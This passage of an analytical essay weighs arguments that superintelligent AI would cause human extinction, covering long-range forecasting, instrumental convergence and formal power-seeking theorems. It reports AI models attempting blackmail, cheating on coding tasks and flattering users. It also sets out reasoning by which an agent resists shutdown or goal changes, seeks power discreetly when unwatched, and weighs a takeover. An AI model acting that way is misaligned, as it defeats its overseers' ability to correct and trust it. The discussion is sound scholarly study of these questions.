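Convergence arguments also differ in how many paths must lead to the outcome. Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, criticizes pessimists who fix on one way a technology might arrive, find a weak step and conclude that the technology never will. An invention needs only one path to succeed, which is a good reason to expect inventions. Many flying machines failed before one worked. But the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly lead to extinction requires nearly all the paths that include superintelligence to end in extinction. A superintelligence that is trying to take over might need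 only one route to succeed, but a long list of routes doesn't show that it would try.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Research on forecasting mostly supports Barnett's "usual pattern". Tarsney reports in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the few studies comparing forecasts over shorter and longer horizons consistently find that accuracy falls as the horizon grows. He adds that very small differences in a complex system's starting conditions can grow into very large ones, and that societies may behave this way.

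The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for political and economic forecasts and compared their accuracy with chance. Tarsney points out that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance but stayed significantly above it, although people often cite Tetlock for the claim that it falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the drop smaller than he had expected. Tetlock's "long-term" results in 2005 mostly covered three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

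Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts with. Many predictions were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or just several good ones. Tarsney knows of no data set for forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

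Some of the precise forecasts that Muehlhauser lists were fairly accurate. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% too high. Population changes slowly, and most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born. A handful of examples can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that accuracy depends on the kind of quantity being forecast as well as how far ahead the forecast looks. In AI forecasting, however, nobody has identified a similarly slow and well-measured quantity that determines whether humanity survives.

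These studies don't refute the claim that some endpoints are easy to predict, because they mostly compare accuracy across time horizons, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare different questions, such as *when* something will happen and *whether* it will. But given these studies, anyone who says that a particular distant outcome is an exception has the burden of proof.

### What a theory of the endpoint should predict sooner

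An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. She may not know its colour, but that doesn't weaken her forecast. If she couldn't give any earlier position, though, it would be hard to see how she knew about the impact. Climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070. Even with radioactive decay, where we can't predict when a single atom will decay, we can predict that about half of a large sample will decay within one half-life.

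It seems fair to expect a theory of AI catastrophe to predict something that would happen before the catastrophe and is less likely under rival theories. It needn't predict which company will lead or what year anything will happen. But a correct theory might predict early signs that come too late to act on, or that look harmless at the time. Those signs would still be predictions, though not very useful as warnings.

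The demand follows from the law of total probability. When a test has two possible results, current confidence in a theory is the average of the confidence after each result, weighted by how likely that result is. If one result would raise confidence, the other must lower it. Yudkowsky was more hopeful in the 2000s, and he attributes the change partly to AI becoming enormous neural networks that nobody can read. By the same rule, a reliable way to read those networks should restore some of his hope.

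Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, searched hard for a testable event to which they gave clearly different probabilities. They ended up with an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3%.

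Someone who had thought the two men's views equally likely would, after that result, give Yudkowsky's a probability of about 67%. The result favours him, but the disagreement was about how fast AI improves, so it is little evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone. An ordinary track record doesn't help with that question, as Yudkowsky notes, because people who bet each year that the world won't end will be right every year until it does.

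### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett and colleagues make this demand in a November 2025 essay and accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of only explaining results afterwards. They say a theory about what current training methods produce should make testable predictions about current systems, but they don't ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. According to the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that systems as capable as today's language models would be so easy to make friendly, and when it happened they said their theory had allowed for it all along.

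Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. They argue that AI systems have strange drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful, so the differences should show in unusual situations. They list six cases:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail.
- Several models chose to kill a person in an invented scenario.
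- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots fed users' delusions.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are rare and recognizably human. People also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than a theory of alien drives.

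In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. argues on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares that some AI behaviour does look alien, such as GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals. S.K. also doubts that it would be much comfort if AIs had human drives, since ordinary people have supported genocide.

Yudkowsky and Soares could count the six cases as evidence that AI drives are alien, but only if they accept that finding no such cases would have been evidence against this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of testing has a 90% chance of turning up some alarming behaviour if AI drives are alien, and a 50% chance if they are not. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the drives are alien should move to 64% after a year with alarming behaviour and to 17% after a year without any. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that everyday friendliness is weak evidence, because we would expect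 it whether or not the drives are alien. But a clean result in the strange, high-pressure situations they care about would have to count for more.

The "human drives" theory has a similar weakness. Almost any bad behaviour has some human precedent, so it's not clear what Barnett and colleagues would accept as alien. Cheating isn't a distinctive prediction of MIRI's either, because researchers knew about this kind of failure before MIRI existed. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay mentions a bicycle simulation from 1998, in which a learning program was rewarded for riding towards a target but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles.

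The two sides also disagree about how strongly an AI's friendly behaviour indicates that it is friendly. Barnett and colleagues write that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that it would be silly to believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because people have long experience of co-workers and almost none of powerful AI systems, and companies train those systems to seem friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice.

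However, they also warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, since a new method could replace today's systems or the systems could redesign themselves. This warning weakens their six cases as much as it weakens the evidence from good behaviour. The more they rely on it, the more their forecast must depend on theory.

Much of that theory is an analogy with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes but produced a species that uses birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection acts only on the genome, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, much as learning does in a brain. Learning of that kind can have predictable results. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will come to condemn it too. One commenter on the forum replied that developers have less control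 than this suggests, because they adjust all those connections through a fairly simple scoring rule and often choose the rule by trial and error. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a different reason to doubt that AIs will have alien motives. Models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of honesty and harm. But a model could have a concept of honesty without caring about it, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

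Other defenders of the extinction argument would drop the word "alien". Another commenter argued that a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, just because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. This version assumes less about what training produces, but it needs a stronger claim in the next step, that even agents with merely different goals would end up competing with humanity for power.

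## Why would AI agents with different goals all seek power?

The usual source for the claim that AI agents with different goals would all seek power is *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007). It describes several "drives" that he expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have. These are tendencies that a system will have unless its designers counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. Without very careful design, he said, it would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His reasoning requires only that the system choose the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

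*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have a reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but nobody would call that a drive.

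### What almost any agent could use

The simplest case is survival. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. It doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence. Bostrom adds that this holds only if the agent's goal extends into the future, and that software that can copy itself may not care what happens to any particular copy.

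An agent also has a reason to keep its goals as they are. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would end up playing less chess. Bostrom considers keeping its goals more fundamental than survival for a software agent, since another program with the same goal could carry on the work. Both allow exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or develop a taste for revenge to deter attackers. A very poor system might accept payment to start caring about a marketer's products.

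Self-improvement is useful because a better algorithm helps with everything the agent does afterwards. Omohundro expects a capable system to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If its programmers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second program to do the work. He also expects such systems to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, because it would always prefer another city to the one it was in.

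Bostrom is more cautious, noting that an agent may lose little by being inconsistent if nobody is likely to exploit it, and may not need to be cleverer if it has reliable advisers. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Finally, almost any project can use more matter, energy, space and time. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources after making them, because it could use them to keep rechecking its count. Each check would add less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no relevant downside. With a single launch of self-replicating space probes, it could collect resources far beyond Earth.

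But Bostrom's case for *unlimited* resource acquisition is mainly about a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals. He says that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may find that acquiring more isn't worth it, and that nobody fully understands how rivalry between superintelligences would affect this.

### Would an agent protect its goals?

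In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the argument about goal preservation. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable steps towards one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with almost any goal, however pointless. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by dropping a goal.

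A critic on the forum LessWrong simplifies an example from *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and stops. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it, so she seems never to have failed to take a necessary means to a goal she had at the time.

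The critic makes the obvious reply that Marian acts before her goal changes. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure you will later lack the means to your end, but make an exception when that means is having the goal itself. Marian can't fail to paint the wall until the second day, and by then she no longer has the goal. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in not taking a necessary step, regardless of when the resulting failure occurs.

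The critic's argument is stronger. Suppose Marian would die overnight unless she took a pill. If she didn't take it, she would again have no goals on the second day, so the same reasoning would excuse her for not taking it, however much she wanted the wall painted.

The argument does expose an assumption about how agents compare futures. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ the agent's present standard for judging it, and Vₜ whatever standard the agent will have at time *t*. One commenter contrasts two things an agent might maximise:

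- the sum of V₀(*s*ₜ) over all future times, which judges the whole future by the agent's present goal
- the sum of Vₜ(*s*ₜ), which judges each moment by the goal the agent has at that moment

An agent that values paperclips, makes ten a day and has 100 days left would resist switching its goal to baking cakes from tomorrow. By its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 1,000 paperclips, while switching is worth only the ten it makes today. An agent that judges its future by whatever goal it will have then would prefer to switch to a goal that is extremely easy to satisfy. An agent that cares only about today's output would be indifferent, because it makes ten paperclips today either way.

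Southan denies that the argument applies only to short-sighted agents. But he grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals. It is still reasonable to expect agents that judge the future by their present goals to preserve those goals, but not every possible rational agent judges the future that way.

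### From useful to catastrophic

Even if all four means are useful, it is a further step to say that agents will pursue them, and another to say how far they will go. Thorstad separates three claims:

- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

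Bostrom's thesis contains the first two claims and treats the second as following from the first. Thorstad shows why the second doesn't follow. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents can have several goals, so to predict whether an agent will pursue something useful, we need to know what it would have to give up and how much it cares about that.

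The third claim is also about how far agents would go to gain power. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he is glad to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people seek great power in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most people don't find world domination appealing. A defender of the third claim has to show that AI agents would be different, and would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

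### How badly misaligned would the agents have to be?

Defenders of the argument usually try to show this by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned, as Carlsmith does in the third of his six steps. An agent without Thorstad's scruples would lack his reasons for leaving the bank alone.

Slight misalignment wouldn't be enough, though. Thorstad describes two kinds that might be. An agent could care far too little about whether people lose control of their future. Or it could care about that, but care about another goal so much that the other goal outweighs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent counts each theorem it proves as +1 and the disempowerment of humanity as −1 billion. Even with that large penalty, it would come out a billion ahead if seizing the world's computers let it prove two billion more theorems.

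Such agents could come from the two training problems described earlier: a score that rewards the wrong thing, and a goal that works in training but causes bad behaviour elsewhere. To show how bad the first could be, Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test millions of compounds. Developers may also miss a bad goal, since they can't easily read a modern system's goals from its inner workings.

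Thorstad doubts that these problems will become catastrophic. He argues that language models understand a good deal about what people mean and consider wrong, so developers don't have to specify a reward perfectly, as they would for a system that took every instruction literally. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It said it would not, because this would cause unnecessary harm. He also argues that broader training leaves fewer unfamiliar situations in which a goal can go wrong. No known case of these problems is close to as severe as the argument requires, and many involve very simple systems.

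The best answer to Thorstad is that GPT-4o's reply shows what it knows about human values, but it may act on different ones. He acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by saying so, which means a deceptive system would give the same reassuring reply as a trustworthy one.

Training might even encourage deception. Developers can penalise power-seeking when they see it, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that power-seeking often produces results that developers reward. A system might then learn to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching closely. Bostrom warned in 2012 of a similar problem, in which a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate for as long as this gets it more digits, and turn against people as soon as it expects to do better without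 them.

This answer weakens Thorstad's evidence but does little to establish the opposite view. If good behaviour is weak evidence of a system's goals, we need some other reason to think those goals are *catastrophically* bad. The boat that circled for points and the system that hoarded shields show that training can produce the wrong goals, but not how wrong those goals will be in a system that understands what its developers wanted.

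### What would count as power?

Wang (2025), in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, argues that the common expectation that a power-seeking AI would want money, computers, weapons or political influence rests on a hidden assumption about the AI's *world model*, its internal representation of how the world works. If that model is very different from ours, it is unclear whether the AI would pursue any familiar kind of power. This weakens the argument from instrumental convergence to extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

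The same uncertainty could also make AI more dangerous. Wang warns that a system with an unfamiliar world model might discover kinds of power that people haven't thought of and so wouldn't guard. An AI also seems likely to want some kinds of power whatever its world model. Money is useful only to an agent that deals with people who accept it, but any computer needs electricity. Wang's argument therefore does more to undermine predictions about what AI systems would seize than to show that people would be safe.

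### When seeking power pays

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a 2024 essay by Carlsmith, divides the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into an AI's ability to plan, the content of its goals, and its incentives. The informal argument holds only if agents plan over long horizons, their goals lack strong limits, and power is easy and safe to obtain.

Agents with longer horizons have more reason to seek power because acquiring it takes time. Suppose an agent can make 100 parts a day, or can stop work for ten days to acquire a second machine that will double its output. Over 15 days, it will make 1,500 parts without the second machine and 1,000 with it. Over 100 days, it will make 10,000 without it and 18,000 with it. Acquiring the machine is worthwhile only if the agent looks more than 20 days ahead.

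How much an agent could gain from a takeover depends on how limited its goals are. Suppose cooperating with people guarantees an agent some fraction of the most it could ever achieve, while a takeover would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. An agent that maximises the fraction it expects to get should attempt a takeover only when the chance of success is greater than the fraction it gets by cooperating. An agent with a modest goal might get 99% by cooperating, so it would need a chance of success above 99%. An agent that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, and has 1% of the computers it could use, might need a chance of only a little over 1%.

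A modest goal doesn't remove the incentive completely. If a takeover had no downside and were certain to work, even the first agent would gain the last 1%. Bostrom makes this point with his example of 32 paperclips. But a small risk or a mild scruple would outweigh that gain.

Whether an agent can gain power easily and safely depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. Rivals might stop it, people might catch it early, or it might be able to buy what it needs at a fair price. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

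The informal argument relies on these three conditions whatever the agents' goals are. Listing many possible final goals, from proving theorems to running shops, therefore adds little support if the agents pursuing them plan only a day ahead or have no realistic chance of taking over. Even agents that meet all three conditions might care enough about people to leave them in charge. According to Thorstad, informal arguments have persuaded so few sceptics that a growing number of theorists are trying to prove mathematically that most goals favour seeking power.

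## What do the theorems about "most goals" prove?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), is the best-known attempt at such a proof. They model an agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent is always in one of a fixed list of *states*. Each *action* moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a *reward*, a number for how good it is to be there. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns at least as much total reward as any other.

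Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the rewards. In their version of Pac-Man, the maze and the ghosts stay the same, but the usual score is gone and the agent could value any state most. They ask which actions would be optimal under most possible sets of rewards. Each set of rewards represents a final goal, so this is a mathematical version of Bostrom's question about what agents with very different goals would do.

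### Three final states against one

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. It stays forever in the final state it reaches, and it is patient enough to care only about that state's reward. If the four rewards are drawn independently at random from the same distribution, with no ties, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so continuing is best three times in four. With *k* alternatives to shutdown, continuing is best *k* times in *k* + 1, which is about 91% of the time with ten alternatives and 99.9% with a thousand.

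The result depends on the agent being able to choose later. If continuing led to A, B or C at random, the agent would compare the shutdown reward with the average of the other three. Each option would then be better half the time, as long as rewards are distributed symmetrically around their average.

Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it with this formula:

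Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

The average is over all possible sets of rewards. V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for starting in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't influence it. The *discount rate* γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a more patient agent. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

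If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. The state from which it can choose A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards. Power in this sense means having options open, and an agent could have plenty of it without controlling anyone.

The theorem covers every way of rearranging a given set of rewards among the states, and it doesn't require the rewards to be set independently at random. Four different rewards can go to four states in 24 ways, of which 18 make going on best and six make shutting down best. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

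The proof of this requires a symmetry. The larger set of options has to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that the states can be relabelled to match everything the agent could do by shutting down with something it could do by going on. Each set of rewards that favours shutdown then has a partner that favours going on, found by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A, so sets that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, the symmetry holds in many environments where shutdown is a dead end. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of other places to end up, so most sets of rewards favour survival.

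The theorem covers optimal agents in worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Irregular chance events can break the symmetry it relies on. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most sets of rewards. They conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

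### When the conclusion reverses

Suppose instead that developers train the agent to accept being switched off, with partial success. Shutdown is now the best state 60% of the time, and A, B and C split the other 40% equally. Going on is therefore best only 40% of the time, even though it still leads to three states and shutdown to one.

The theorem is still true. It compares this distribution of rewards with its rearranged versions, in which A, B or C has the 60% chance of being best and shutdown has 13.3%. In each of those versions, going on is best 86.7% of the time, so three of the four versions favour going on. But this doesn't help a forecaster who knows that the developers produced the one that favours shutdown.

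In terms of the law of total probability, the agent's possible goals are the paths, and the theorem is only about what an agent would do given its goal. A forecast also needs the probability of each goal, and counting all goals equally is just an assumption about those probabilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be right, but it is a claim about how hard alignment is, and the theorem doesn't support it.

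### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. In the paper's simplified Pac-Man, the agent can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and a fruit is the best outcome in four of them, while death is best in two.

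The same counting works for agents that don't maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli describe one that reads a number from 1 to 6, dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. If every setting that leads to death has *n* separate counterparts that lead to survival, the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least *n* to one. The result doesn't apply to an agent that chooses death whatever its settings.

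Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects treasure from many rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasures could not send it anywhere else. A later method, Go-Explore, explores much better, and changing the rewards probably could redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced training would, for most rewards, produce agents that seek power in the real world. But if developers can redirect a method towards many outcomes, they can also direct it towards safe ones. Whether they would succeed depends on their skill and on how training works, neither of which we can learn by counting the settings.

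The result also depends on what the settings control. Suppose an agent in the game will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible first moves. If its settings determine which *move* it values most, at least four-fifths of the rearranged settings lead it to choose a different move and die. If they determine which final *outcome* it values most, most settings lead it to climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

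Turner has become more doubtful about how well such results apply to real systems. According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, training with a reward doesn't ensure that an agent will pursue that reward in new situations. So a result that holds for most rewards may not hold for most trained agents. Turner later wrote that the field of AI alignment rests partly on confused ideas, and worried that some policy proposals in Washington were based on unsound arguments. He particularly criticised the use of counting arguments to predict deceptive AI.

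Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training mathematically. They consider only goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training fitted two goals, getting the coin and getting to the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

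Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or go on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. Because training never reached these new states, swapping their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown, which the agent collects once, with the reward for a state it can visit repeatedly.

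The value of those repeated visits depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent needs two steps to reach such a state and can then stay there. With a discount rate of 0.9, its visits are worth nine times as much as a single visit on the first step. With a rate of 0.4, they are worth only two-thirds of that single visit, and the argument fails. If the agent can revisit *n* states often enough, at least *n* out of *n* + 1 of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown.

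The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative. Otherwise, an agent might shut down to avoid negative rewards. The most important assumption, though, is that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit. Krakovna and Kramar list it among the simplifying assumptions they would like later work to examine or relax.

CoinRun gives a reason to doubt it. The agent learned the wrong goal, but not an arbitrary one, since it ran to the end of the level, where it had always gone in training. What an agent values in new situations seems to depend on what it learned in old ones. The fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) is therefore not an estimate of how often trained agents will resist shutdown, although a predictable wrong goal can still be harmful.

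### Which choices would random goals favour?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still finds little support for predicting catastrophe. In his model, the agent assigns a value to every possible way the world could be. Each world has the same expected value, and the agent's actual value for it is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. How much the agent values one world is independent of how much it values any other.

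Under these assumptions, when an agent makes a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the actions are. Gallow finds three biases, which appear only when the agent has more than two actions to choose from or makes several choices in a row.

One bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose two actions each lead to a single known world, while a third could lead to any of an enormous number of worlds. The third action's good and bad possibilities nearly cancel out, so its expected value is always close to average. It is best only when the other two are both below average, which happens 25% of the time. Each of the others is best 37.5% of the time. In Gallow's own example, the actions differ less in uncertainty, and their chances of being best are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that each of *n* actions has at least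 a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, or 12.5% when there are four.

An agent with random desires is also more likely to keep them than to change them, at least in simple cases. Suppose the agent will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires now would make it certain to take the first. It has two possible results if it keeps its desires, since it can take whichever prize it prefers, and only one if it changes them. If each of these three results is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it does best to keep its desires two times out of three.

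The remaining bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. If an agent can take today's prize or wait to see many others, it will probably wait, for the same reason that continuing usually beat shutting down in the example with A, B and C.

Gallow finds no similar general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. The option that leads to more choices can also be the one more likely to kill the agent. He describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Playing has a one in six chance of killing the agent, but if it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires would be more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

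For similar reasons, Gallow doubts that these biases make human extinction likely. People would resist in ways that are hard to foresee, so trying to remove humanity may not make the future more predictable. A world without other agents might also present fewer choices. In a reply to a reader, Gallow noted that the biases can conflict. An early action that opens up more choices is part of more plans, but it may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

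He also warns against confusing *more likely* with *likely*. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Gallow's assumption about unrelated values is strong. Under it, one can't infer anything about an agent's opinion of a world with 1,001 paperclips from its opinion of a nearly identical world with 1,000. Most goals that people discuss don't fit this assumption, because an agent that wants more paperclips, theorems or money generally wants still more of them, which is why extra resources would help it. His results therefore show that one can't predict that agents will seek resources without assuming something about their goals, not that realistic agents would have no use for resources. When a reader questioned his assumptions, Gallow agreed that this was the place to object, but asked which probabilities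 he should use instead. Anyone who wants to predict what "most" goals would lead to has to say which probabilities to use.

### Why power doesn't always give a ranking

Tarsney proves more from weaker assumptions. He assumes that a random agent is as likely to have any given set of values for outcomes as to have the same values rearranged among those outcomes. He doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent, and he allows every pattern of values except complete indifference.

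He defines an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. A random agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power, because extra options can't make the best available option worse. If the extra options improve the agent's control in every direction, almost any agent will choose the more powerful situation and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

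Survival roughly fits this definition, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get about the same result as a dead one. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which gives more power.

Tarsney proves this with an example, illustrated here with ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at 8.3% each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should take the first option, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

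Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts both agents' choices. Even a forecaster who has no idea which outcome an agent loves or hates may need to know whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Treating all outcomes alike therefore doesn't determine how probable different goals are. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose unless we know more about where their goals come from.

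The problem mostly disappears when an agent has a chance of *near-absolute* power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such an agent could avoid nearly any disaster and achieve nearly any aim, so easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents would both want that power. They might still decline if they already had almost everything they wanted, or if trying to take over required too great a sacrifice. In a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can get close to absolute power and seeking it means giving up a quiet life, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence might be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

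He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, as might happen between people and a misaligned AI. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems' goals will be anything like random, but he notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

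### The trouble with counting states

Describing the same choice differently can also change the result. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem by Turner and colleagues implies that most sets of rewards favour going there.

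The earlier example shows how easily this happens. Replacing the shutdown state with ten dreams gives the agent 13 final states to choose from instead of four. If all 13 rewards are set independently at random, one of the dreams is best 77% of the time. The agent that usually avoided shutdown now usually chooses something very like it, and the outside world is the same either way.

Thorstad argues that counting the possible states with and without shutdown doesn't reveal much about whether agents will avoid it. If counting were a good guide to behaviour, developers could make AI safer just by adding dreams to the shutdown states. But a sensible agent would probably regard all the dreams as much the same and not care how many there were.

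A defender could answer that most of the goals people worry about concern the outside world. An agent that wants paperclips has no use for dreams, however many there are. That is reasonable, but the prediction of the agent's behaviour now depends on what its goals are about rather than on how many goals there are.

Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had a rearranged version of its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those values gives a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more harmful rearrangements without making him more likely to have one of them. An AI system trained on human writing might likewise have learned its values in a way that made most rearrangements very unlikely. How far real training achieves this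 is an empirical question, and the theorem doesn't model training.

### The dispute over counting arguments

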